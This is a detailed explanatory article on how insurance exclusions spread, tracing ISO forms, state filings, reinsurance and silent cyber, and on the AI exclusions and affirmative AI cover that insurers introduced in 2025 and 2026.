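# How insurance exclusions spread when a new technological risk appears

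## How an insurance exclusion is written and spreads

An insurance exclusion is a clause that removes a named cause or type of loss from what a policy would otherwise cover. Some exclusions, such as those for war or damage the customer causes on purpose, are about as old as the policies they appear in. Insurers often add others when a new technology or a new kind of lawsuit begins to produce losses that their prices did not account for. Because insurers use the same drafting bodies, buy cover from the same reinsurers and read one another's wording, many of them tend to add an exclusion within the same few years, creating an exclusion wave.

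Artificial intelligence is the latest risk that insurers have begun to exclude, and most forecasts of how far the exclusions will spread draw on an earlier case. Forecasters who look to cyber insurance expect exclusions to grow alongside a new market in dedicated cover. Those who look to terrorism expect insurers to withdraw until the state agrees to bear the worst losses. Those who look to asbestos expect exclusions to arrive only after insurers have sold policies that will have to pay. Others expect insurers to leave most of their AI exclusions unused for fear of losing customers. All four forecasts depend on who drafts a clause and who can impose it on others.

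### From draft to signed policy

The basic American business policy is the commercial general liability policy. It opens with a grant of cover, in which the insurer promises to pay when other people claim against the customer for injury, property damage or certain advertising wrongs. The grant is deliberately broad, and exclusions then narrow it. Anything within the grant that they don't exclude is insured, even if the insurer never thought of it.

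Most new exclusions are added by endorsement, a page that changes the policy's terms, because adding a page is much quicker than replacing the form. Insurers can also reduce cover less visibly by revising the base form or narrowing definitions. Fenwick, an American law firm, warns policyholders to look for these changes as well as for a page headed "exclusion".

The history of the pollution exclusion in the general liability policy is unusually well documented because it ended up in an antitrust suit. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), now part of the data company Verisk, drafted the exclusion and writes the standard forms that most US commercial insurers build on. ISO's 1973 form covered pollution if it was "sudden and accidental", but some courts read that phrase to include slow leaks, which insurers had meant to leave out. ISO began to review the form in 1977, and the drafts it proposed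 in 1984 still kept the old pollution cover. The final 1986 version excluded pollution losses but offered similar cover through an optional buy-back, in which the insurer restores cover for an excluded risk for an extra premium. This account comes from *Brief for the Petitioners in No. 91-1111* (Shapiro, Geller and colleagues, 1992), submitted to the US Supreme Court on behalf of the insurers. Its blame of the courts is one side's view, while its filing history relies on an ISO executive's affidavit that, according to the brief, nobody contested.

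Before insurers could sell policies on the new forms, ISO sent its 1984 proposal and four later sets of revisions to all 50 state insurance departments. Thirty-five held public hearings, some rejected earlier versions, and 42 approved the final forms. Insurers were still slow to adopt them, partly because, according to PropertyCasualty360's *History of the CGL Policy* (2017), nobody fully understood the forms' implications.

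The last step is the sale. A broker asks for a quote on the customer's behalf, and an underwriter at the insurer decides which endorsements to add. The customer then receives a set of documents. PropertyCasualty360's *2007 Commercial General Liability Policy* (2012), describing a rival to ISO's form, lists a declarations page, a separate set of common conditions and one or more endorsements alongside the main form. An exclusion binds a customer only if it is in that customer's set, which can be checked by reading the form numbers. CG 00 01, for example, is ISO's standard liability form. *Is It ISO or Is It Memorex Insurance Company?*, from the Big "I" (the American association of independent insurance agents), explains that the four digits after the form number give the edition date, which can differ from the date the form took effect in a given state. ISO's exclusion for generative AI, CG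 40 47, is an optional endorsement that ISO wrote after insurers asked for one, according to the Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

### Who has to approve the wording

States do most of the insurance regulation in the United States, and most require insurers to submit their policy wording for review, a step called a form filing. Few customers can negotiate the wording, so an official checks it for clauses that are vague or take away too much coverage. The filing rules also help protect insurers from antitrust law. Competitors that agreed on what none of them would cover would ordinarily risk violating it, but *Policy Form Standardization* explains that federal law generally exempts joint drafting where states require filing and review.

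State rules for filing policy forms vary. NAIC's *Form Filing Methods for Property/Casualty* (2024), a chart from the state regulators' association, sorts them into three types. Under prior approval, the insurer must wait for the regulator's consent, though in New York it can also use a form that the regulator has not disapproved within 30 days. Under file and use, the insurer must file before using the form but needs no specific consent; Colorado requires a certificate 31 days ahead. Under use and file, the insurer can sell the policy first and file afterward, within ten days in Missouri. South Dakota exempts commercial policies, and many states waive or loosen the rules for large commercial buyers. The same exclusion can therefore be in force in one state and still pending in another.

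Once a regulator approves an exclusion, the insurer may use it but doesn't have to. The Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026) calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool". Insurers file early to start the regulator's review period, then may add the exclusion only to the policies of customers they consider high-risk. The number of filings is therefore a poor guide to how many customers have lost cover.

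Most of this does not apply to surplus-lines insurers, which are not licensed in the customer's state and sell cover that licensed ("admitted") insurers will not. Their 2024 premium was $131 billion, or 12% of US property and casualty insurance, according to NAIC's *Surplus Lines* (2025). Regulators supervise the transaction chiefly through the licensed broker, who must check that the insurer is eligible and pay the premium tax. No state has to approve the wording first, so a surplus-lines insurer can put a new exclusion into the next policy it signs, but no state guaranty fund will pay the customer's claims if the insurer fails.

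London has no equivalent of the state filing office for commercial policies. Much of its specialist business goes through Lloyd's of London, a marketplace of separate underwriting syndicates. The Lloyd's Market Association (LMA) drafts model clauses that underwriters may adopt, alter or ignore. The LMA does not necessarily act first. David Powell, its head of technical underwriting, said of AI that the association was "waiting for an instruction from a market", in Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* (2026). Lloyd's itself, however, can impose requirements. A July 2019 bulletin required underwriters, in every policy, either to exclude cyber losses or to cover them expressly, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026).

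### The chain of contracts

A single business often has several insurers covering it in layers. If a manufacturer wants $25 million of liability cover, a primary insurer, which sells the basic policy, might pay the first $1 million of any claim, and one or more excess insurers the rest. The most common form of excess cover is the umbrella policy. Verisk's *ISO's Standardized Commercial Liability Umbrella Insurance Program* describes an umbrella insurer that pays once a claim exceeds the limits of the policies beneath it, and takes over entirely if earlier claims have used up those limits.

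Each of these insurers buys its own insurance from reinsurers. Under a reinsurance treaty, a contract usually renewed every year, the reinsurer agrees to take a share of the insurer's losses. The direct insurer generally has to pay its customer first and then seek reimbursement, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2019). If the treaty excludes something that the customer's policy covers, the insurer must still pay the customer and bears the loss alone.

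Treaties also renew mostly on a few dates. Artemis' *Reinsurance renewals news* gives the main ones as 1 January, when much of the world's liability reinsurance renews, then 1 April, 1 June and 1 July. Customers' policies expire throughout the year, so a term that reinsurers change on 1 January takes about twelve months to reach all of a primary insurer's annual policies, even if the insurer passes it on at every renewal.

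### Which year's policy pays

The 1986 revision also gave insurers two versions of the general liability policy. Under an occurrence policy, the traditional kind, the insurer pays for harm that happened during the policy's term, however late the claim. Under a claims-made policy, it pays for claims that arrive during the term, even if the event came earlier. The claims-made form also let the insurer and policyholder agree on a retroactive date, and it didn't cover events before that date.

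Suppose a medicine harms a patient in 1987 and the patient sues in 1999. Under an occurrence policy, the 1987 insurer pays, from a premium it set twelve years earlier. Under a claims-made policy, the 1999 insurer pays, unless the policy's retroactive date is later than the injury.

An insurer that adds an exclusion to its occurrence policies in 1995 does not change the coverage it sold for harm that happened in 1987. The same exclusion added to a claims-made policy at the 1999 renewal bars a claim made that year, even for harm in 1987, because the 1999 wording governs. A late exclusion helps an occurrence insurer least with long-tail losses, whose claims arrive years or decades after the policy is sold. Harm that builds up slowly is worse still for the insurer, because more than one policy may apply. In *Montrose Chemical Corp. v. Admiral Ins. Co.* (1995), the California Supreme Court held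 that all the policies in force while the damage continued could potentially cover it.

### Silent exposure

Insurers rush to add exclusions when they discover that their policies may already cover a risk by accident. This is called a silent exposure. The policy neither names nor excludes the risk, so the insurer may have to pay for it without having priced it.

In 2024 fraudsters cloned the image and voice of the chief financial officer of Arup, an engineering firm, in a video conference, and the firm lost $25 million in transfers from Hong Kong. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to show how one loss can involve several kinds of cover. A specialised deepfake endorsement may cover the cost of responding to the fraud. The stolen money is a matter for crime insurance, where the dispute is over whether AI-generated content counts as a "direct"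 communication. Policies written before convincing fake video existed don't address that question, which weakens the insurer's bargaining position because the original grant of cover still applies. *AI liability in casualty* (2026), by the reinsurance broker Howden Re, makes the same point about AI generally, that an insurer is left with its basic promise to pay when the wording is unclear.

When a policy neither expressly covers nor excludes a risk, the insurer can add an exclusion or sell affirmative cover, which insures the risk by name. The better choice depends partly on whether the risk is insurable.

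### What makes a risk insurable

The usual starting point is a list that Baruch Berliner published in 1982. Leung and colleagues boil it down to six conditions:

1. Losses must be random, so that nobody can choose when they happen.
2. The insurer must be able to estimate how often losses will come and how big they will be, or it has nothing to base a price on.
3. Losses must be largely independent of one another, because pooling customers helps only if they do not all claim at once.
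4. The worst possible loss needs a ceiling, and one the insurer can survive.
5. A premium high enough for the insurer must still be low enough that customers will pay it.
6. The loss must not be the customer's own deliberate act, nor should having insurance tempt the customer into carelessness.

The number of conditions varies by source. Leung and colleagues say they compressed eight criteria into these six, while *AIDS and the Limits of Insurability* credits Berliner with nine and adds that they overlap. The list is still useful for distinguishing kinds of problems. Leung and colleagues score an AI system's false statements as meeting all six conditions. The failure of one widely used AI model does not meet the third, fourth or fifth, since thousands of businesses could claim at once. Insurers call this accumulation, and they cannot solve it by raising the price if nobody will pay the higher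 price.

An insurer may exclude an insurable risk because it has no data yet or because it wants to sell the cover separately, so an exclusion does not prove that a risk is uninsurable. Using public marketing and filings rather than signed policies, Leung and colleagues found that some insurers offer to cover many of the AI risks that others exclude.

### Four routes

Exclusions spread most strongly from reinsurance treaties to primary policies. When a reinsurer excludes a risk at renewal, the primary insurer can keep the whole risk, find another reinsurer or exclude it too. A reinsurer with many clients can force this choice on all of them on the same date, as happened with terrorism at the January 2002 renewals. The primary insurer may then have a treaty that already excludes the risk before a state regulator has approved the matching exclusion in its policies. Pressure can also start with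 primary insurers. Musselwhite (2025), in *Silent AI risks drive product development and reinsurance review*, reports that the law firm DAC Beachcroft expects that insurers will check whether their reinsurance matches the AI cover they sell, and that reinsurers may set conditions or exclude AI risks.

*Hartford Fire Insurance Co et al v California et al* (1993), the United States Supreme Court case over the 1986 forms, concerned how hard reinsurers may push for changes to policy terms and whether they may do so together. The states alleged that American insurers had joined with American and London reinsurers to boycott ISO's occurrence form. The insurers called it ordinary bargaining over terms. In both accounts, reinsurers influenced the drafting. According to the insurers' own brief, several state commissioners discussed the reinsurers' concerns about the old forms when they reviewed the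 new ones.

The second route is through ISO's library of standard forms. Verisk's *Your Business Stronger and Better with ISO* advertises programmes in 29 lines of insurance and 54 jurisdictions, with about 5,000 regulatory filings a year. ISO drafts a clause once, files it for insurers that authorise it to, and sends out circulars giving advance notice, as Verisk's *ISO's Policy Forms* describes. A small insurer with no drafting staff can therefore get an exclusion at almost no cost, in the same words its competitors use. Most exclusions in the library are optional. Occasionally ISO makes an endorsement mandatory under its rules and later adds the wording to the main form, as it did in response to the Montrose ruling, according to the Big "I".

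The third route starts with excess insurers. They collect a comparatively small premium for a very large limit, so one extreme verdict hurts them most, and they have reason to exclude an uncertain risk early. Insuraviews, a firm that tracks filings, reviewed more than 40,000 forms that insurers filed between 1 January and 21 April 2026. It counted 5,498 exclusions in umbrella and excess lines against 2,389 in general liability, and its presenters told the Big "I" that they expected primary insurers to follow. This mechanism is weaker than the treaty's because an excess insurer cannot make the primary insurer do anything. If only the upper layers exclude a risk, the customer has a gap in cover above the first million. The primary insurer may still copy the clause once customers have accepted it higher up, or add it under pressure from the same reinsurers. Wording also moves upward, since ISO's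 umbrella form takes its language from the general liability policy underneath.

The last way exclusions spread is between lines of insurance and between countries. Howden Re's brokers point out that one AI loss could become a claim under liability, cyber, professional or product cover, depending on the facts and the wording. Once insurers in one line exclude the loss, customers and their lawyers will look for a policy that does not, which gives insurers in other lines a reason to write their own exclusions. Exclusions can also spread through firms that work in several countries. Lloyd's syndicates wrote 16% of US surplus-lines premium in 2024, so London underwriters deal directly with American wording and lawsuits. But the spread can stall. In June 2026, five months after ISO's AI exclusions took effect in the United States, Insurance Insider reported that the London market had not responded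 with similar exclusions.

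## The AI exclusions filed so far

In 2025 W. R. Berkley, an American commercial insurer, introduced what lawyers at Hunton Andrews Kurth called the first "absolute" AI exclusion. Berkley wrote it for three specialty policies: directors' and officers' liability (D&O), which protects executives against suits over how they ran a company; errors and omissions (E&O), which covers claims over faulty professional work; and fiduciary liability, which covers people who manage employee benefit plans. The clause excludes any claim arising from the actual or alleged use of AI, by the customer or by anyone else.

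The date of Berkley's clause is less certain than its wording. Hunton's lawyers described the clause in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, in issue 148 of 2025, which suggests late May. Leung and colleagues say Berkley filed the form, PC 51380, late in 2025. Both may be right, because surplus-lines insurers need no state approval, and the Big "I" names Berkley among the surplus-lines insurers that had used AI exclusions before ISO's took effect. Berkley could therefore have sold policies with the clause for months before filing it in any state.

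ISO published six generative AI forms in July 2025, and insurers began filing them a month later, according to trade journalist Mark Rosanes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. Three apply to general liability. CG 40 47 is the broadest, CG 40 48 excludes only advertising claims, and CG 35 08 is for separate policies covering products and finished work. All three have a January 2026 edition date, which is probably why some trade reports give January as the month of release.

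Large insurers had started filing before then. PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks* cites a *Financial Times* report of 23 November 2025 that AIG, Great American and Berkley had asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities. By the spring of 2026 Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers had made similar requests. Leung and colleagues also list Cincinnati Financial, Frederick Mutual and Philadelphia, as well as specialist insurers of architects and engineers, whose exclusions applied from the January 2026 renewals. The Big "I" reports that in some states a few insurers have also filed homeowners' forms that exclude certain claims over AI-generated content.

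### What the filing counts measure

The largest published count comes from Trades Coverage, a licensed insurance seller and marketplace. Rosanes reports that it found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, in the District of Columbia and every state except Minnesota. Of these records, 2,369 were already in force. There had been none in mid-2025, and monthly filings peaked at 413 in February 2026.

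These records come from SERFF, the electronic system that insurers use to submit forms to most states, and from Florida's own system. Because Trades Coverage counts by state, an insurer that files one form in forty states probably adds about forty records, and a group with several licensed companies could add more. The average is about 82 records per jurisdiction, which is many filings but not necessarily many insurers. "In force" means that an insurer may now use the form in that jurisdiction, not that any policy contains it.

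An insurer normally files a given form once in each state, so monthly filings fall when the big insurance groups have finished, even though the forms already filed remain available. The drop after the February peak therefore does not show that insurers lost interest.

Trades Coverage sells insurance and could gain customers among contractors who worry about a gap in their cover, so its description of the danger should be treated with caution. Its count is less of a concern, since anyone can check state filings. But the count leaves out surplus-lines insurers, which don't file forms with the states, and it can't show whether an insurer has narrowed a definition elsewhere in the policy, one of the less visible methods Fenwick describes.

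The filing tracker Insuraviews used a different method and got compatible results. Its presenters told the Big "I" that seven insurers made more than 60% of the generative AI filings they reviewed between January and 21 April 2026, with Liberty Mutual and AXA making almost 28%. About 40% of the filings were for umbrella and excess policies. The presenters took the concentration of filings as a sign of ISO's influence rather than of many insurers writing their own exclusions. They also called it "a coordinated market adjustment", but insurers that use the same drafting service will produce similar filings without coordinating.

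Insuraviews found that regulators had approved just over 41% of the filings and rejected fewer than 1%, so most of the rest were presumably still under review. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites a higher figure from the technology news site *The Information*, which reported that states had approved more than 80% of the requests to exclude AI from general liability policies, with Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approving the most.

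### How often insurers use the exclusions

AIG filed generative AI exclusions because it wanted the option to use them, but it told the *Financial Times* that it "has no plans to implement them at this time". PYMNTS reports that AIG, in its filing with the Illinois regulator, called generative AI a "wide-ranging technology" and said that events leading to claims would probably become more common.

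Others expected much faster adoption. George Lewin-Smith, co-founder of Testudo, told the Big "I" that he believed 95% of insurers would "immediately employ" ISO's exclusions. Testudo sells cover for the excluded losses, so he had a commercial interest in the forecast. Verisk, which sells the forms, also predicted rapid adoption.

That had not happened by the middle of 2026. In June, people in the market told Insurance Insider that they did not often see American insurers or reinsurers using the exclusions. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms, said in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Jergler that insurers would probably use the filed exclusions, but that nobody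 would know how widely until policies came up for renewal. Howden Re's brokers thought soft market conditions had slowed adoption in the United States.

Reports from later in the year suggest that more customers are now seeing the clauses. The broker Gallagher said in August that the exclusions had started to appear in general liability policies, according to *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that an insurer might refuse to pay for a structural failure caused by an error in an AI-assisted drawing, even if staff had reviewed the drawing. It adds that a contractor could unknowingly break the insurance terms of a public contract, because many public agencies assume that a standard policy still provides the old cover. By November, Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, was describing AI exclusions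 as spreading through both general liability and E&O policies.

Brokers have good reason to warn clients early, so their warnings are weak evidence of how common a clause is. In September Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reported that most insurers still did not mention AI in their policy wording and that the market had no clear standard. In October John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and called for a more nuanced approach, according to Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*.

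AI exclusions may be most common in surplus lines, which is also the hardest part of the market to count. Josh Everdell, head of casualty at Howden Re, said the movement on exclusions was "largely on the excess and surplus lines side". The thousands of public records therefore probably overstate how many customers of licensed insurers have lost cover, and they contain no information about customers of surplus-lines insurers.

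### London's different course

American insurers have mostly drafted exclusions, while several London insurers have drafted wording that confirms cover. The LMA had issued no equivalent of ISO's forms by June 2026, though David Powell of the LMA told Insurance Insider that he saw growing interest in stating explicitly what AI-related cover a policy provides.

London's drafters had considered exclusions. *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a presentation to the LMA's Wordings Forum that April, covered an absolute exclusion for AI risks, new wordings in the market, and questions that underwriters might ask customers. The LMA had also published a report on generative AI and E&O insurance. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, of the law firm Slaughter and May, explain that the report distinguishes a professional's failure to notice a mistake in an AI system's output, which an underwriter may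 be willing to cover, from losses caused by a fault in the customer's own software, which the underwriter will not cover. Those losses could recur across the business and would normally be a matter for technology or cyber insurance.

The first kind of claim is familiar to London underwriters. George Harris Hughes of Howden Re said that much of what people there call AI liability "is really just negligence with an AI label on it". If a surveyor relies on a faulty AI calculation, the surveyor's professional policy can cover the error as it would an arithmetic mistake. An AI exclusion would remove cover that the insurer already knows how to price.

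By October 2026 some British insurers had moved from implied cover to express AI wording across major commercial lines, while American insurers remained focused on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. Express wording can still be narrow. The "AI Clarifying Endorsement" that Beazley, a London insurer, introduced for cyber policies addresses attackers who use AI. Brokers still have to check whether the policy covers losses caused by the customer's own AI system, according to Rosanes (2026), in *What Beazley's AI cyber endorsement does and doesn't cover*.

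An insurer can also refuse a risk without writing an exclusion. Mosaic, a specialist insurer, covers some software with AI features but won't insure the output of large language models such as ChatGPT. PYMNTS reports that Mosaic's head of cyber insurance for Europe told the *Financial Times* the technology was "too much of a black box". Chubb covers some AI incidents but not widespread ones that would hit many customers at once, and the Australian insurer QBE has offered limited cover for fines under the European Union's AI Act, according to Tom's Hardware.

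### Cover that names AI

Insurers were selling affirmative AI cover before ISO published its exclusion forms. Munich Re was selling AI performance cover in 2018, AXA XL added generative AI to its cyber policies in October 2024, and Armilla began selling AI liability insurance in April 2025. The exclusions are sometimes said to have created this market, and Hunton's lawyers wrote in 2025 that one had led to the other, but the dates don't support that for the earliest products. Most of the launch dates below come from Leung and colleagues.

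| Date | Seller and product | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Munich Re, aiSure | A software seller's guarantee that its AI will perform as promised |
| 2024 | Vouch, with Hiscox's Corix division | AI risks of technology start-ups |
| October 2024 | AXA XL, cyber endorsement | Some generative AI risks |
| April 2025 | Armilla, backed by Chaucer and Axis Capital | AI liability, with limits up to $25 million since January 2026 |
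| May 2025 | Google Cloud programme, with Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re | AI endorsement for Google Cloud customers |
| July 2025 | Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Failures of AI agents, up to $50 million, tied to an audit |
| December 2025 | Coalition, deepfake endorsement | The cost of responding to a deepfake |
| January 2026 | Testudo | Errors, injury, copyright and data claims from generative AI |
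| March 2026 | HSB, part of Munich Re | AI liability for small businesses |
| March 2026 | Apollo's ibott syndicate, with Marsh | Autonomous vehicles on Uber's network |
| 2026 | Apollo's ibott syndicate | General and product liability for AI developers, with separate cover for users |
| September 2026 | Beazley, cyber endorsement | Cyberattacks in which the attacker uses AI |

Several of the sellers are managing general agents, firms that design and sell policies while other insurers carry the risk. Leung and colleagues note that Lloyd's syndicates stand behind many of them. American businesses whose local insurers exclude AI may therefore get replacement coverage from London.

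Some insurers exclude AI from some policies while covering it in others. Chubb filed to exclude AI from general liability policies and also helps insure Google Cloud's customers. AXA was one of the two biggest filers of exclusions in early 2026, while its AXA XL division sells a generative AI endorsement. These insurers seem to be deciding which policy should pay for AI losses, and at what price.

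Standalone AI policies are still small and selective. Limits run from $2 million to $50 million, and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand, according to PYMNTS. Testudo planned to insure businesses that use other firms' AI, but not AI developers or companies that customise a model, the Big "I" reports. Trades Coverage found no licensed insurer offering contractors a standalone product that restores what the exclusions remove. Bill Pieroni of the software company DXC told Insurance Insider he expects the standalone market to reach $1 billion in annual premium by 2029.

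### Fifty-five threats and twenty-six products

Leung and colleagues have made the most systematic attempt to compare exclusions with affirmative cover. They listed 55 ways AI can cause a loss, mostly from security catalogues, and compared them with 26 insurance items: 14 affirmative products, six older types of policy such as cyber and D&O, and six exclusions or groups of exclusions. For each of the 1,430 pairs, three people separately judged from public material whether the item affirmatively covered the threat, excluded it or was silent on it, or whether the material gave no position. They settled disagreements by discussion and, where doubt remained, chose the more cautious code.

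About two-thirds of the pairs had no public position, usually because the product had nothing to do with the threat. The other 461 break down as follows:

| Code | Pairs | Share of pairs with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |

This does not mean that insurers cover more than half of AI risk. If a product page mentioned "hallucination", meaning false statements that an AI system presents as fact, the coders marked it affirmative without seeing the contract, and Leung and colleagues treat the affirmative share as an upper bound. The pairs also have equal weight, whether the product is a start-up's policy with a few customers or a standard form available to most of the industry. AIUC and Coalition's AI cyber endorsement together supply 85 of the 243 affirmative marks.

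The exclusion figure is fragile for a different reason. Berkley's absolute exclusion accounts for 39 of the 91 marks, and the exclusions for architects and engineers account for another 33. ISO's forms have only three. The paper's coding rules require marking every threat that an exclusion's wording would capture, but for ISO the coders counted only threats that the public wording directly names. They warn that a literal reading of "arising out of" would reach much further. The matrix therefore understates what ISO's wording excludes, perhaps by a wide margin. It may still overstate the exclusions' practical effect, because it doesn't account for whether any insurer has attached the forms to a policy.

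Copyright and other intellectual property claims had nine marks for affirmative coverage, and hallucination had eight. No product affirmatively covers "shadow AI", employees' use of AI tools that their employer hasn't approved, and several exclude it. No product covers the combined losses insurers would face if one widely used model failed. Insurers are offering to cover separate mistakes but not losses that could occur at the same time.

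### The January 2027 renewals

Howden Re's brokers call 1 January 2027 a natural pivot point. They expect a growing number of insurers to exclude generative AI and AI agents, which act with little human direction, from general liability policies. They also expect American insurers to begin actively pricing AI as the date approaches. An insurer could exclude AI for some customers and charge others more.

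These predictions concern the policies that insurers sell to businesses. An AI exclusion in reinsurance treaties would have a stronger effect, as the terrorism exclusions did in January 2002. As of early December 2026, there was no public report of such a clause for the January renewals, but treaties are private contracts, so one could contain an AI exclusion without outsiders knowing.

The public evidence on reinsurers' willingness to cover AI risk is mixed. *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns* (Araullo, 2026) reports that Lockton Re, a reinsurance broker, warned in February that the gap between intended and actual coverage was widening for both insurers and reinsurers. Lockton Re prepared the warning with Armilla, which sells AI cover. But Armilla's backers include Swiss Re and Greenlight Re, so at least two reinsurers have explicitly agreed to take on AI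 risk.

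## The view that AI will follow cyber insurance

Forecasters who use cyber insurance as a guide expect cover for AI losses to move from ordinary business policies to separate ones. They argue that insurers will exclude their silent exposure to AI as they notice it, customers will want the cover back, and a new market will develop to sell it.

Lyons (2026) states this view most plainly in *Arising Out of AI?*. Twenty years ago, he writes, insurers found that their standard property and liability policies were covering hacking and data breaches, which nobody had priced. They responded with many exclusions and "a booming market in dedicated cyber products", and Lyons expects the same pattern with AI, only faster. He thinks insurers have good reason to act, because AI can repeat a single mistake many times. A badly calibrated vision system on a production line could pass a whole run of defective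 goods before anyone noticed, leaving the manufacturer with thousands of identical claims.

In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026) are more optimistic and rely less on exclusions. They predict that fears about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Several existing kinds of liability insurance already cover it silently, and they expect the "tiny bits" of affirmative AI cover now on sale to grow as cyber insurance did. They also advise courts to take AI liability one category at a time. A court deciding who pays when an AI system injures someone can ask whether insurance is available for that injury, without settling other kinds of AI claim.

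Early case law gives them some support. Researchers who read 559 US federal court opinions involving AI found that judges had mostly applied existing legal doctrines instead of creating new ones, according to Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*. Existing policies are easier to apply to claims decided under existing doctrines, provided the policies have no AI exclusion.

Insurance sellers like the comparison too. Gallagher calls the industry's experience with silent cyber a "proven playbook" and cites a forecast that standalone AI liability insurance could reach $4.8 billion by 2032. Munich Re's head of AI insurance predicts that exclusions will create "repurchase demand", according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a research paper on how an AI insurance market might work. Both firms stand to earn money if that happens. The paper is more doubtful. It describes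 exclusions as a healthy correction of mispriced cover, but says that an insurer that excludes AI also stops learning about AI claims, which leaves it with "no clear path to re-entry".

### Separate cover came before most exclusions

The cyber insurance market did not begin with exclusions. *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) traces standalone cyber insurance to the late 1990s, when the first sellers disagreed about what they were insuring. A Chubb executive expected claims over material that companies published online. Ty Sagalow of AIG wanted to cover the income a business lost when attackers knocked its website offline. The broker Marsh designed a product around hacking, fraud and viruses.

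Early cyber insurers had no useful claims data. Sagalow priced AIG's cover by treating an attack like a fire and asking technology managers how often attacks might happen and how long recovery would take. He later called the result "a complete guess". The cover was profitable. AIG reportedly had about $100 million in sales, and claims cost only 11% of premiums. Insurers limited their risk by selling few policies with low limits, and some used the early policies to collect claims data.

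Privacy law then gave companies a new cost to insure. By 2007 more than half of American states required businesses to notify people whose data they had exposed, and notification is expensive even if nobody sues. The earliest state-approved cyber policy that the researcher Sasha Romanosky and his colleagues found in the three largest states also dates from 2007. Cyber policies typically paid for notification, legal defence and regulators' penalties, but only some covered lost income, data recovery or ransoms. Meanwhile insurers were fighting in court to avoid paying for data breaches under older policies, which gave customers a reason to buy cyber cover even where those policies had no exclusion.

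London's marine insurers adopted an early exclusion, the *Institute Cyber Attack Exclusion Clause* (CL 380, 2003), which removes cover for losses from the use of a computer "as a means for inflicting harm". A shipowner whose vessel ran aground because a hacker had altered its navigation system would have no cover, but one whose navigation software failed might still be insured. The clause became common in marine and energy insurance but did not spread much further.

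In the United States, ISO's main data-breach exclusion for general liability policies, CG 21 06, is dated May 2014, about seventeen years after insurers began selling separate cyber policies. It removes coverage for claims over the disclosure of confidential or personal information. A narrower companion form, CG 21 08, does so only in the part of the policy that covers advertising and privacy wrongs. ISO later split its generative AI exclusions in much the same way.

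### The British regulator's warning

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers' finances, was worried that cyber insurance was growing while other lines were in a soft market. Its staff met insurers, reinsurers, brokers and security firms between October 2015 and June 2016. The PRA sent the results to chief executives on 14 November 2016 in a letter titled *Cyber underwriting risk*. The PRA was already using the term "silent" cyber risk and judged the risk to be material.

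Almost everyone the PRA met accepted that silent cyber could cause large losses, but most insurers had no sound way to measure them. Exclusions were rare in property and liability policies and in reinsurance treaties. Aviation underwriters said their risk was zero or minimal, which the PRA found "concerning". Insurers also accepted that some policies, such as D&O, could not reasonably exclude cyber losses. The PRA added that there was a legal reason to act quickly, because as attacks became better known, an insurer would find it harder to argue that it had never meant to cover them.

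Many accounts of silent cyber start later, with NotPetya, destructive malware that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world on 27 June 2017. Gallagher credits the attack with forcing insurers to confront the problem, and Leung and colleagues say the concept emerged after it. But the PRA had finished its investigation and consulted on new guidance before the attack. According to its page on *Cyber insurance underwriting risk* (2017), it published the final version on 5 July, eight days after NotPetya, with no material changes to its proposals, so the attack can have had little influence on the guidance.

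In its supervisory statement, also called *Cyber insurance underwriting risk* (2017), the PRA expected insurers to reduce their unintended exposure to cyber losses but did not tell them to exclude cyber. It suggested charging for explicit cover, adding a robust exclusion or setting a specific limit. An insurer could include cyber cover at no extra charge if its board had assessed the possible losses. The PRA also defined cyber losses to include accidents such as lost data, whereas CL 380 addresses only deliberate harm. By July 2018 speakers at a London marine insurance conference were warning that Lloyd's and the PRA wanted CL 380 extended to non-malicious events, according to Insurance Marine News' *Marine cyber threat causing problems for t's & c's* (2018).

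### What NotPetya cost insurers

Most of NotPetya's insured losses were "silent", meaning they fell on policies that insurers had not written for cyberattacks. Evans (2018), in *Petya cyber industry loss passes $3bn driven by Merck & silent cyber*, reports that Property Claim Services, the Verisk unit that estimates catastrophe losses, put the total above $3 billion in November 2018, with roughly 90% of it silent. The drug maker Merck accounted for $2 billion: $1.75 billion of silent losses and $250 million under cover that named cyber. On those rounded figures, nearly all of the remaining $1 billion was silent too, so the size of Merck's loss does not explain the high silent share.

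According to Verisk's *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?*, PCS in July 2019 attributed about 85% of the NotPetya loss to property policies that neither covered nor excluded cyber. Artemis reported that most of the money was for business interruption, the income a company loses while it can't operate. More claims were appearing in other lines of insurance. Two years after the attack, shareholders of FedEx, whose subsidiary TNT Express was hit, had just filed the kind of suit that directors and officers (D&O) policies cover.

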